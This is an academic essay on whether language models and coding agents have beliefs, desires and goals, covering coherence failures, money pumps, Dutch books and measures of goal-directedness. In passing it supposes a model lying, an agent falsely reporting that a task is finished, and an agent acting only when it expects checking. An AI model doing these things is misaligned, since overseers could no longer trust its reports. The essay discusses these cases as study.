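Goldstein and Levinstein reject the objection that a language model does not act because it produces only text. They argue that a person whose whole life took place through text could still have beliefs and desires, and that much human action already happens through text. Some models also control robots. Google's PaLM-E could find a bag of crisps on a counter and pick it up.

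Early evidence of planning in language models comes from games such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. GPT-3 offered more if it had previously played the responder. GPT-4's offers did not change with this experience, but it asked for a smaller share as responder if it had previously been the proposer. These shifts may show strategic thinking, but a system that reacted to anything in its prompt could also produce them.

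Coding agents provide better evidence. They break a large task into parts, write and debug code across many files, and try something else when a plan fails. Many write out a plan as a list and then follow it. An interpretationist would naturally say that such an agent has beliefs about the code, a desire to meet the user's specification and an intention to carry out the plan.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that it is still an open question whether language models have the right dispositions. They raise three complications: users set the goals, models keep no memory between sessions, and training produces only shallow dispositions. They think a fourth problem, the instability of models' behaviour, may be the most serious. They expect representationalists to reach an answer more easily, because researchers can inspect every internal state of a language model but not of a human brain.

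### Goals from the user

Goldstein and Levinstein worry that if an agent's goals come entirely from a prompt, any desire an interpreter attributes to it is parasitic on the user's instructions. But whether someone has a desire doesn't depend on where it came from, and neither of Stalnaker's definitions mentions a desire's origin. An accountant who audits a company because her manager told her to still intends to finish the audit, and she is irrational if she refuses to open the books.

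Chai and Railton observe that people specify most of the goals of current AI systems, while the systems form their own subgoals and plans. They do not think agency in general has to work this way, since people and animals also revise their final goals. The human role in setting goals matters less when an agent runs for a long time, because a one-sentence request can lead it to adopt dozens of subgoals that the user never considered. The user of a self-driving taxi, for example, names a destination but could not specify every manoeuvre.

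A coding agent may have no desire to fix a particular bug until someone asks, and may lose that desire when the user cancels the request. A standing desire to do what users ask would explain both changes, but there may also be no lasting desire underlying the agent's separate tasks.

### Memory between sessions

The second complication is partly out of date. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Chai and Railton report that most modern agents already have memory components. Lasting memory may not be necessary for desire anyway. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) compare a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and depends on notes and photographs. They say the notes restore the agency he lost through amnesia. His condition makes his projects fragile, but he clearly has desires.

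Stored notes preserve an aim only if the agent acts on them. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, object that a memory store only adds text to the prompt. The language model does not change, and its next output can contradict the record. Two agents can also share a store, or one agent can switch between several. A researcher could test whether an aim has persisted by leaving an unfinished plan in the store and opening new sessions with differently worded prompts. If the agent resumed the plan each time and adapted it to changes in the code, the stored text would serve much of the function of an intention.

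### Shallow dispositions

Goldstein and Levinstein, citing Raphaël Millière, point out that training methods such as human feedback may produce tendencies that depend on the prompt, without any real weighing of one norm against another. Pre-training, post-training, the developer's instructions and the user's request all shape what an agent does, with no clear order of priority among them. An interpreter looking for a set of desires may then find a patchwork of competing tendencies instead.

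Long tasks are a useful test of this worry because small errors accumulate. Barandiaran and Almendros imagine an agent that follows a cake recipe with 98% accuracy and still ends up with eggshells in the mixture and the cake in the fridge. An agent with a 98% chance of getting each step right completes 100 steps without error about 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13) and 300 steps about 0.2% of the time. An agent that reliably finishes tasks of that length must therefore make very few mistakes or correct the ones it makes.

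Coding agents correct their mistakes and keep working towards the same result. This is good evidence that a single goal guides their behaviour during a run, but much weaker evidence about what they want across runs. An agent that works steadily on a program for hours may still refuse a harmful request in one wording and comply with it in another.

### Instability and identity

Goldstein and Levinstein call this sensitivity to wording "instability". If a small change to a question leads to very different behaviour, it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by different means. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation might contain a different agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Alternatively, one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might produce all the outputs, and a model that contradicts itself might be lying.

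The two replies support different predictions. If each conversation has its own agent, an aim observed in one conversation is a poor guide to the next, whereas a model with a hidden stable goal should keep that goal when the prompt changes and alter only its methods. The second reply also risks explaining nothing, because "pleasing the user" is vague enough to fit almost any helpful output. It is an explanation only if researchers can say in advance what the model would do when pleasing the user conflicts with following the instructions.

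Perrier and Bennett make a broader case that language model agents are not normal agents. They identify four "pathologies" of the underlying models:

- Models are stateless: they keep no record of one exchange unless someone supplies it in the next.
- They are stochastic, so the same prompt can produce different outputs.
- They are semantically sensitive, so a slight change of wording can have large effects.
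- They are linguistically intermediated, which means that they deal with the world only through descriptions in tokens.

Perrier and Bennett argue that these features make it hard to satisfy conditions that any agent must meet. An observer should be able to tell the agent apart from its surroundings and from other agents. It should remain the same agent within and across sessions, and its descriptions and actions should be consistent. They think that memory, tools and planning modules help, but that everything still passes through the language model and a single contradictory token can ruin a plan.

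Some of the four pathologies undermine agency more than others. Only the language model is stateless. If the agent is the whole system, the harness keeps its state in a growing record. Randomness matters little if the agent reaches the same outcome through different steps, as a person solving the same problem twice might. Semantic sensitivity is more damaging because it can change the outcome. Perrier and Bennett grant that how far these features undermine agency is largely an empirical question, and they call for developers to measure, before and during use, how well an agent keeps its identity.

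### Playing a role

Murray Shanahan and colleagues recommend thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. As Shevlin explains their view, users can predict what a chatbot will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires, much as readers do with characters in a novel, without supposing that it really has them. Shanahan and colleagues offer this mainly as a helpful way to think, and avoid strong claims about what underlies the role. Shevlin also considers a stronger version, which denies that models have any mental states.

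Role-play explains some odd behaviour well. When Anthropic had a version of Claude run a small vending business, the model wrote that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It had no body, and nothing else it did fitted the stated intention. People often write about what they feel and plan, so a model trained on human text would produce similar statements whether or not it had any feelings or plans. A model's statements about its desires are therefore poor evidence of them.

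Role-play normally requires a player, which is a difficulty for the strong version. An actor can portray an angry man without being angry, but the actor must really intend to portray him. If a language model has no intentions, something else has to explain why treating it as a character with intentions predicts its behaviour so well. One possible explanation draws on the parlour game "exquisite corpse", in which each player adds to a story after seeing only a fragment of it. The story can make sense even though no player planned it.

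Shevlin thinks this comparison suits pre-trained models, which drift between voices, better than it suits modern assistants, which keep a fairly stable character while searching the web, using other software and cooperating with other agents. Unlike an actor playing a safecracker, who does not usually open the safe, a model with tools that plays a programmer really does edit the files. By Stalnaker's definition, a character that reliably produces a working program can plausibly be said to want one, even if the underlying model wants nothing.

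### A higher standard

Barandiaran and Almendros draw on theories that tie the mind to a living body, and set three conditions for autonomous agency. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all of them:

- **Individuality.** The agent produces or sustains itself as something distinct from its surroundings. The bacterium's metabolism builds its own parts, including the membrane around it.
- **Normativity.** The agent's own existence determines what is good or bad for it. Sugar keeps the bacterium alive and poison destroys it.
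- **Interactional asymmetry.** The agent is the source of its dealings with the environment. The bacterium swims up the gradient, whereas a patient whom a nurse keeps alive is, in that respect, not acting.

A language model fails the first condition because people build and maintain it, and its own activity does not keep it in existence. It fails the second because someone else chose the training objective that sets its standards, and nothing is at stake for it. It largely fails the third because it does nothing until a prompt arrives. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that tools and a growing record of its own outputs bring a system closer to meeting the third condition, since its earlier text shapes what it does later. They think such a system still falls short of genuine agency without the other two. They call it an "interlocutor automaton", a kind of library that talks.

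Barandiaran and Almendros also admit that a different theory of mind gives a different answer. If thinking is the processing of representations, language models can easily count as agents. Their argument therefore depends on the claim that ends must grow out of an agent's own self-maintenance. Human goals cast some doubt on that claim, because people pursue projects that do nothing for their survival. They reply that habits can form a self-sustaining network too, and that a philosopher who struggles to write well is preserving an identity. Even so, the means-end norm applies to anyone who intends an end, whether or not the end helps to sustain them, so a system could fail all three conditions and still be means-end incoherent.

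### Lower standards and matters of degree

Some accounts of agency require much less than a living body. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and systems trained by supervised learning are not. Both learn to give suitable outputs for their inputs, but supervised learning improves each output separately, as when a program learns to label photographs. Reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output leads to, so it can produce a system that makes a move now to be in a better position later.

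Under this test, pre-training does not make a language model an agent, because it rewards each prediction separately. Reinforcement learning on whole programming tasks does, because an early decision to read a file can lead to a reward many steps later. A chatbot whose training rewards single replies is a less clear case. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes instead that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model how things would turn out if it acted in one way or another. A chess program that searches through possible moves does this explicitly.

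Chai and Railton assign each system a profile across their seven capacities rather than looking for a single dividing line. Early versions of ChatGPT score low because they only react to prompts. An agent asked to buy a cinema ticket scores higher if, without being told to, it checks the listings and reviews, considers what the user has liked before and then pays. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, has a great deal of autonomy and learning ability within those games and none outside them.

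Shevlin also treats belief and desire as matters of degree. Some human mental states are only partial cases of belief. People with Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced a relative, yet often don't try to find out where the real relative went. A language model's beliefs could likewise resemble ordinary ones in some ways, such as combining to produce new conclusions, and differ in others, such as disappearing at the end of a conversation. Shevlin can therefore distinguish a language model from a chess program, whose "beliefs" concern only chess.

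The table applies each account to a chatbot without tools, a program such as AlphaZero and a coding agent.

| Account | Chatbot | Game-playing program | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | Uncertain, because its behaviour varies with wording | Wants to win, on Dennett's liberal version | Strong case during a run, weaker across runs |
| Representationalism | Represents the world; whether it represents ends is unknown | Depends on how it represents winning | As for the chatbot, with more behaviour to explain |
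| Stable identity | Fails | Largely passes | Fails in part, even with memory |
| Strong role-play view | A character with no one behind it | Does not apply | A character with real effects |
| Autonomous agency | No | No | No, though closer on the third condition |
| Learning from consequences | Unclear | Yes | Yes, if it learned from whole tasks |
| Graded capacities | Low | High but narrow | Higher than the chatbot and broad, with goals from users |

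The game-playing program has a more stable identity than the coding agent, although the coding agent can do far more. Perrier and Bennett expect this kind of trade-off, because the flexibility that makes language models useful also makes their identity less stable.

### When an abandoned plan is irrational

A game-playing program that always makes its highest-rated move steers towards winning, but it can hardly be means-end incoherent, because it has no separate step at which it could keep the end, recognise the necessary move and fail to intend it. A coding agent can be incoherent in this way if, for example, it writes that the tests must pass and that only a change to the date code will fix them, then reports that it has finished when it hasn't made the change.

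That outcome has several possible explanations. As the prompt grew longer, the plan may have stopped influencing the output, which would be closer to forgetting than to irrationality. The agent may have had a different goal, such as producing a report the user would like, and chosen good means to achieve it. Or the written plan may never have guided the agent. Perrier and Bennett warn that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reaches its output.

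Researchers can test these explanations by intervening. If a short reminder is enough to make the agent resume the plan, forgetting is the likely cause. If the agent carries out the plan only when it expects someone to check, it probably had a different goal. If editing the written plan doesn't affect what the agent does next, the plan was not an intention. The agent is most plausibly irrational when it usually carries out its plans, has not forgotten this one and still fails to act on it.

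## Whether a next-word predictor can choose coherently

Norms of practical rationality also govern how preferences fit together. The best known is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Goldstein argues that language models cannot reliably meet this norm because of how they produce text. When a user asks a model which of two options it prefers, it gives an answer that is likely to follow the question, whereas an ideally rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. Goldstein holds that predicting a likely answer is a different task from maximizing expected utility, and that no amount of extra computing power will turn one into the other.

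If Goldstein is right, no language model is an ideally rational agent, though a model could still be a rational agent in the weaker sense, as people are. He also raises the more radical possibility that models are too incoherent to have beliefs and desires at all.

### What the argument assumes

Goldstein assumes that an ideal model's token probabilities respect the meaning of the text, which he calls semantic coherence. If the model gives "yes" a probability of .4 after "Is A true?", it should give "no" a probability of .4 after "Is A not true?". He also assumes that the model spreads its probability over several answers to questions about likelihoods and preferences. He puts each question in a fresh context, so the model's input does not include its earlier answers.

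These assumptions can lead a model to give inconsistent answers. Suppose A and B cannot both be true, and the model gives each a .4 probability of "yes". Semantic coherence then requires a .8 probability of "yes" for "A or B". Under greedy selection, which always takes the most likely answer, the model denies A, denies B and affirms "A or B". Some philosophers would excuse this because they think people may assert their best guess on each question separately, but the same pattern is harder to excuse in choices that cost money.

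### The money pump

Goldstein imagines a model that divides its probability among four rankings of three options. Each ranking implies an answer to any question about which of two options is preferred.

| Ranking | Probability | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B over C | .4 | A | B | A |
| B over C over A | .2 | B | B | C |
| C over A over B | .2 | A | C | C |
| C over B over A | .2 | B | C | C |
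| **Likeliest answer** | | **A (.6)** | **B (.6)** | **C (.6)** |

Every ranking is transitive, but the most likely answers form a cycle. The same thing happens in Condorcet's voting paradox, where each voter has a consistent ranking but majorities still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

A trader can exploit the cycle. If the model holds A, it will pay a small fee to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It ends up with A again, having paid three fees. The trader can repeat this for as long as each offer comes in a fresh context.

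An agent that maximised expected utility would weigh how good each option might be. Suppose first place is worth 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0. Option A then has an expected value of 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1, and B and C also come to 1. The agent would be indifferent between the three options and would not pay for any of the swaps.

The problem remains when answers are sampled at random. With these numbers, three independent answers form a cycle 28% of the time (.6³ + .4³). Sampling can also produce conflicting answers to the same question, which greedy selection would prevent.

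### The Dutch book

In Goldstein's other example, the prompt describes a casino and asks for the price at which the model would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays $100 if a proposition is true. As before, propositions A and B cannot both be true. The model divides its probability among three hypotheses about the right prices, each of which is coherent.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Bet on A | Bet on B | Bet on "A or B" |
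|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .4 | $30 | $40 | $70 |
| 2 | .3 | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| 3 | .3 | $20 | $10 | $30 |
| **Likeliest answer** | | **$30 (.4)** | **$40 (.4)** | **$30 (.6)** |

The last two hypotheses differ on A and B separately but match on "A or B", so together they outweigh the first on that bet. The model therefore buys a bet on A for $30, buys a bet on B for $40 and sells a bet on "A or B" for $30, which leaves it $40 down whatever happens. If A or B turns out to be true, it wins $100 on one bet and owes $100 on another. If neither is true, no bet pays out.

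A person with the same uncertainty would average the hypotheses. Their price for A would be .4 × 30 + .3 × 10 + .3 × 20 = $21. The same calculation gives $25 for B and $46 for "A or B", and since 21 + 25 = 46, nobody could make a Dutch book against them.

### How far the examples generalise

Goldstein goes too far in concluding that cycles are unavoidable once a model spreads its probability over enough rankings. Suppose a model's odds of choosing A, B and C are always in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. It then chooses A over B with probability .67, B over C with .67, and A over C with .80. These probabilities can come from a mixture of transitive rankings in which the most likely ranking has a probability of only .38. The model respects meaning and is very uncertain, yet its most likely answers always fit the ranking A over B over C.

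This pattern is a natural one for a language model. A model first gives every token a score, called a logit, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

where uᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that this is mathematically the same as a standard economic model of choice, in which a person picks the option with the highest utility plus some random noise. The scores play the part of utilities. Next-word prediction can therefore have the same form as noisy utility maximisation.

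However, the equivalence guarantees consistent scores only within a single prompt. In Goldstein's example, the model favours A over B and B over C by odds of 1.5 to 1. If each option kept the same score across questions, the model would favour A over C by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, a probability of about .69. Instead, it chooses A over C with probability .4, so the scores must change from one question to the next. Whether a real model's scores change this way depends on its training, not just on the fact that it predicts the next word.

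### Incoherence and minds

Interpretationists do not require perfect coherence to attribute beliefs and desires, since people are often incoherent too. Goldstein gives the example of an organism that maximises its expected utility 95% of the time and chooses at random the other 5%. The best description is still that it more or less maximises utility. Human failures of coherence may also come from particular biases that distort an otherwise sensible process.

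He thinks neither description fits a language model. The model always follows its token probabilities, which explains its failures exactly, so they are not noise around a utility function. Interpretationists may therefore have to deny that models have beliefs and desires.

An explanation in terms of desires can still be useful when the mechanism is fully understood. A complete description of someone's neurons would explain every movement of their hand, but it would still be useful to know that they wanted a drink. Similarly, token probabilities explain the last step in producing an answer, but not why a coding agent gives a high probability to the edit that will fix the bug. Buchanan and Foster's result also weakens the contrast between following token probabilities and acting on desires, since following token probabilities can amount to maximising a utility function with noise. Goldstein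 mentions a closely related idea, "Boltzmann rationality", but leaves it for others to explore.

How often the failures occur therefore matters. Goldstein suggests that, on some theories, models might have beliefs and desires if they were coherent at least as often as people are.

### Consistency within one context

Goldstein accepts that a model can avoid these traps if it sees its earlier answers. Once a conversation contains the claims that A is 30% likely and B is 40% likely, a capable model can be certain that "A or B" is 70% likely. The underlying model would still be incoherent across conversations, but each conversation could contain a coherent context agent.

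In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked language models for the probabilities that a stock's next daily return would fall within various ranges. In one especially incoherent case, GPT-OSS-120B gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of .4000 and .3833 but gave the combined range .8167, more than their sum of .7833. The model's answers were incoherent on average when they asked each question in a separate session, but the incoherence almost vanished when they put all 14 ranges and combinations of ranges in a single prompt.

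Filbry and colleagues found a similar contrast using questions about future events. Across separate conversations, they could make Dutch books against the models in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and probability law. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. They conclude that the models can apply the laws of probability but lack a picture of the world that persists across conversations.

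A context agent's preferences may depend on the order of the questions. Suppose Goldstein's imagined model rules out any ranking that conflicts with its earlier answers. If the first question is about A and B, the model chooses A, and A will end up first in its ranking. If the first question is about C and A, the model chooses C, and A can no longer come first. Both conversations are coherent, but they produce agents with different preferences.

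Goldstein compares this to "resolute choice", in which a person sticks to an earlier decision even when their current preferences favour something else. He asks whether the first answers give the context agent a real set of preferences or only override its remaining conflicting ones. A researcher could look for a difference by asking the agent to reconsider. It should give the same answers again if its preferences are settled, but might change them if it was only staying consistent with its transcript.

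### Coherent states inside the network

A model's outputs could be incoherent even if its internal states were coherent. Goldstein illustrates this with a person trapped inside a language model who can control only its token probabilities. The person's beliefs and desires might be consistent even though outsiders would see only a series of foolish bets.

He discusses researchers' attempts to find such states in token probabilities, from which Hofweber and colleagues derive a model's credences, and in the internal activity that probes measure. He objects that neither plays the role that belief plays in action. A person's beliefs combine with desires to make some actions more attractive than others, whereas a language model's internal states lead to an output by making it probable, without involving desire.

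Probabilities cannot stand in for values, because the two combine differently. The probabilities of incompatible outcomes add up, so if A has a probability of .3 and B has .4, "A or B" has a probability of .7. The value of "A or B" is the average of the two values, weighted by their probabilities. If A is worth $10, B is worth $20, and they are equally likely, "A or B" is worth $15.

Goldstein admits that this objection isn't decisive. A network could work out the value of each option in its earlier layers and then carry out its choice by giving the best option a high token probability, much as a brain might settle on an action before sending signals to the muscles. He replies that the outputs would still be too incoherent to count as the product of beliefs and desires. This reply depends on his earlier result, so it fails for any model whose token probabilities don't produce cycles.

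Experiments can test whether an internal state has the right role, as in Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella example. A similar test for desire would change how the model represents the value of an outcome. If the model's choices shifted across many tasks and still depended on its beliefs about how to reach that outcome, this would be good evidence that its beliefs and desires work together.

### Token probabilities that break the assumptions

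A model could also escape by breaking semantic coherence. Goldstein sketches a model that treats some questions as primary and makes its other answers fit them. If it gave "no" a probability of .6 for both A and B, it would give "no" a probability of 1 for "A or B". Its outputs would be consistent, but it would predict text less accurately, because people who accept A usually also accept "A or B". Training to predict text should therefore push a model away from this solution.

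The remaining option is for the model to be nearly certain of its answers. If it puts more than half its probability on one ranking, its most likely answers will always follow that ranking. Goldstein doubts that models will become so certain, because training on varied text favours varied predictions and because developers add terms to the training objective that penalise extreme predictions. This doubt is reasonable for a pre-trained model asked about matters on which people disagree.

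Reinforcement learning weakens Goldstein's reason for expecting uncertainty, although he calls this training irrelevant because the model still outputs probabilities over words. His reason was that models learn to match varied text, whereas reinforcement learning rewards them for what their answers achieve. If the rewards were all that mattered, the ideal model would put all of its probability on the best answer.

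In practice, developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. The ideal new probability of an answer is then proportional to

old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model starts with a .4 probability of choosing A over C, choosing A earns one more point of reward, and β is .2. The reward multiplies the odds in favour of A by e⁵, or about 148, which raises the probability of A from .4 to .99. This breaks the cycle in Goldstein's money pump. It also shows how value can shape token probabilities.

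Real training may not work this well. If developers reward A over B in one setting, B over C in another and C over A in a third, they could reinforce a cycle in the model's preferences. But there is some evidence that training can help. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasts made a model's probabilities harder to exploit, even though the training did not directly reward consistency.

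### Reasoning before answering

A model that reasons before it answers can calculate the expected value of each option and add the result to its context. Suppose it must choose between a guaranteed $5 and a 10% chance of $100. Once it has written that the gamble is worth $10 on average and that it should maximise its winnings, "gamble" is by far the most likely continuation, and it is also the option with the highest expected value.

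In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on four axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, and found that models that reasoned before answering satisfied them more often. Reasoning models also tended to choose the gamble with the highest expected value without being told to. Qwen3, a small model, switched sharply from the sure payment to the gamble at about the point where the gamble became worth more.

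Reasoning does not remove all uncertainty, because a model may reason differently each time. The overall probability of an answer is its average probability across all possible lines of reasoning, weighted by how likely each line is. If the reasoning leads to A in 60% of runs and B in 40%, the model may put all its probability on one answer at the end of every run and still give different answers in different runs. The answer may also not follow from the reasoning. In one example from Tak and colleagues, a model choosing between $20 and $30 concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", then chose the $30.

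### How inconsistent current models are

Experiments so far suggest that real models are often inconsistent for a different reason from the one Goldstein gives. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) showed five models pairs of wrongful acts and asked which was worse. Between them, the acts violated seven moral principles, such as fairness and loyalty. They turned reasoning off and recorded each model's probabilities for its first token, repeating the test at six levels of severity and with the acts in either order. This gave 60 sets of choices.

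In 36 of the 60 sets, the most likely answers fit a single ranking of the seven principles. This test is demanding because a cycle in any one of the 35 groups of three principles is enough to fail it. When every choice also had to have a probability of at least .9, only 8 sets passed. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model, passing the first test in 10 of its 12 sets and the stricter one in 6.

Wasson and colleagues also checked whether each set of probabilities could have come from a mixture of transitive rankings, as the probabilities in Goldstein's example do. Only 13 of the 60 sets could have, so in most cases the models violated semantic coherence, the assumption from which Goldstein derives the cycle. Sensitivity to presentation is a likely cause, because swapping the order of the two acts changed the ranking, or how it failed, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

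Choices between investments were more consistent. Buchanan and Foster tested 12 models, also without reasoning, on portfolios with different returns and risks. They averaged over the two ways of labelling each pair to cancel out any preference for a label. Eleven models' choices were then transitive at least 95% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku's were transitive 86% of the time. Every model favoured a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk. But when the two portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured one label, and adding an obviously worse third portfolio changed how strongly they preferred one of the original two. These effects can reverse a choice only when the options are close in value.

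These results do not apply directly to reasoning models, which Andrews and Sarkar included in their study of stock forecasts. They measured incoherence as the profit that someone betting against a model could guarantee for each dollar staked. The average ranged from about 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

GPT-OSS-120B answered 95% of the questions the same way all five times, so random sampling explains little of its incoherence. Its answers depended on the details of each prompt. Most of the irrelevant remarks that Andrews and Sarkar added to the prompts made it less coherent, including one about a phone battery at 70%. A model can therefore be almost certain of each answer and still be incoherent, because it treats related questions differently.

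The rate also depends on which norm a test covers. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone, while Mistral Large did so in 10% of cases. On questions where the probability should have moved in one direction as some quantity increased, all five models listed, including these three, moved it the wrong way in 28% to 33% of cases. So no single figure can show how irrational a model is, and a comparison with people would have to use the same questions for both.

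### Competence without ideal rationality

Coding agents now complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so ideal rationality is not necessary for competence. A cycle in a model's preferences does most harm when someone can keep offering trades to a model that has forgotten the earlier ones. A coding agent usually has a record of what it has done, and many of its options differ so much in quality that it chooses the better one however the question is worded. Tests also catch many of its mistakes. An unstable preference among three equally good variable names does no harm as long as the agent picks one and keeps using it.

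Several agents working on one program in separate contexts are at greater risk of inconsistency. Each could make consistent choices that conflict with the others', such as using a different format for storing dates. A shared record of decisions would help, as earlier answers do within a single conversation.

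## What it is for a system to pursue a goal, and how this is measured

A system pursues a goal when its behaviour keeps bringing about the same outcome even when circumstances change. This does not require fully coherent preferences, since coding agents finish long tasks without them. To identify goal pursuit, an observer has to specify an outcome and a range of circumstances, then check whether the system adjusts its behaviour as needed to reach that outcome.

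Goal pursuit comes in degrees. Systems differ in how reliably they reach an outcome and in how many kinds of disturbance they can handle. A ball released anywhere inside a smooth bowl rolls to the bottom, but a ridge in its path would stop it. A thermostat can handle more, since it runs the heater for longer when someone opens a window, but if an electrician swapped the heater for a cooler, the thermostat would make a cold room colder. A chess program finds a new route to checkmate as its opponent's moves change, but it can do this only in chess. A coding agent can get tests to pass despite many kinds of change to its files and tools.

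This definition concerns only behaviour. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) instead treats goals as representations inside the system that orient it towards actions likely to achieve them. On this account, the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour is that goals combine with new knowledge. For example, a coding agent that reads that the test server is down until noon can work on the documentation in the meantime, whereas a thermostat cannot use such information.

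### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation that compares two kinds of explanation. A "device" explanation lists how the system responds to each input. An "agent" explanation names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take the best available action for reaching it. The observer gives each kind a starting probability of one half and updates these probabilities by Bayes' theorem as the system acts.

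They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The agent explanations covered four goals, one for each balloon. The device explanations covered about 10¹⁴ sets of rules, which determined each move from the triangle's last move and what was in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanations made its path about 940 times as likely as the device explanations did. When it ran in circles or followed the walls, the device explanations fitted better. When it moved randomly, both fitted badly, and the triangle was rated 92% likely to be a device.

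Dennett's own examples show how the method treats other systems. A falling stone is a device, because Newton's laws predict its path more simply than a desire to reach the ground does, and the same is true of a rolling ball. A thermostat is on the borderline, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that proposed moves for the Go program AlphaGo is a clear agent, even when it doesn't search ahead, because describing it as a device would take an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. The same reasoning favours treating chess programs and coding agents as agents.

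### Adapting to a different world

Simple explanations can be wrong about what would happen in other circumstances. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. A method that considers only what a system actually does might classify the rock as an agent that wants to stop the water. But the rock would not change if the pipe were wider. The paper therefore defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule that links what a system observes to what it does.

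In one of their examples, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability .9 and on the left with probability .1. The ground is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chooses with probability .75 and slips the other way with probability .25. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability .75 × .9 + .25 × .1 = .70, and choosing left gets it with probability .30. Suppose the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four. The cheese is still more likely to be on the right, but the mouse should now choose left. If it learns to do so after enough trials, its choices depend on their consequences.

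By this criterion, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would not adapt if its heater cooled the room instead. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this. Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The trained policy is fixed, so it is not an agent by itself, but the policy and its training process together are, because training in a different world would have produced a different policy.

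A chess program that searches ahead can adapt if someone gives it new rules, whereas a frozen network that learned the old rules will keep following them. Coding agents also have fixed weights, but they are an exception because they can learn within a run. If a command that used to save files starts deleting them, the agent can read the error report and use another command. It has to find out about the change first, so a failure to adapt may show only that the agent lacked information.

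### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a number in place of a verdict. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is higher the better a goal predicts what a system does. The goal takes the form of a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. For every level of success that the system could achieve, they find the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming that anything with a goal must be good at reaching it. They then take whichever of these policies best predicts the system's actual behaviour and compare it with guessing. For a single decision, the formula is

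MEG = max E[log π(d | s) − log(1/n)]

where π(d | s) is the probability that a policy gives to action d when the system observes s, n is the number of possible actions, E is the average over what the system actually does, and max means that the best-predicting policy counts. The logarithms are natural.

Suppose a mouse can see whether some cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives a probability of .8 to going towards the cheese and .2 to going away. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move is .8 × log .8 + .2 × log .2 = −.50. Guessing gives each direction a probability of .5, and log .5 = −.69. The mouse's score is the difference, −.50 − (−.69) = .19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores .69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse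 that always avoids the cheese also scores .69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

The score depends heavily on which outcome the observer chooses. If the outcome is the system's own actions, every system that acts predictably gets the maximum score, which is a version of the point that any behaviour maximises some utility function. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little value in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. For a coding agent, a better choice of outcome would be whether the tests pass. Even a ball rolling in a bowl would score highly if the observer chose the bottom of the bowl as the outcome and treated the ball's direction at each moment as a decision.

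The table extends the three proposals to all four systems, most of which their authors did not test.

| System | Agent or device? | Would it adapt? | Does a goal predict its behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling ball | Device | No | Yes, if its direction counts as a decision |
| Thermostat | Borderline | Only together with its designers | Yes, with room temperature as the outcome |
| Chess program | Agent | Yes if it searches using rules supplied to it; no if it is a frozen network | Yes, with winning as the outcome |
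| Coding agent | Agent | Yes, if it can learn of the change during the run | Yes, with passing tests as the outcome |

The ball example shows why prediction alone is not enough to identify a goal. Kenton and colleagues' criterion excludes the ball because it would move the same way even if its movements had different consequences. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure, MEG, covers behaviour only in observed circumstances, and that testing systems under altered conditions might separate true goals from spurious ones. MEG is also hard to calculate for large systems, and their experiments used a grid of 40 squares.

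### Capability and its use

A system may fail to reach an outcome because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to separate these. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

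(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance)

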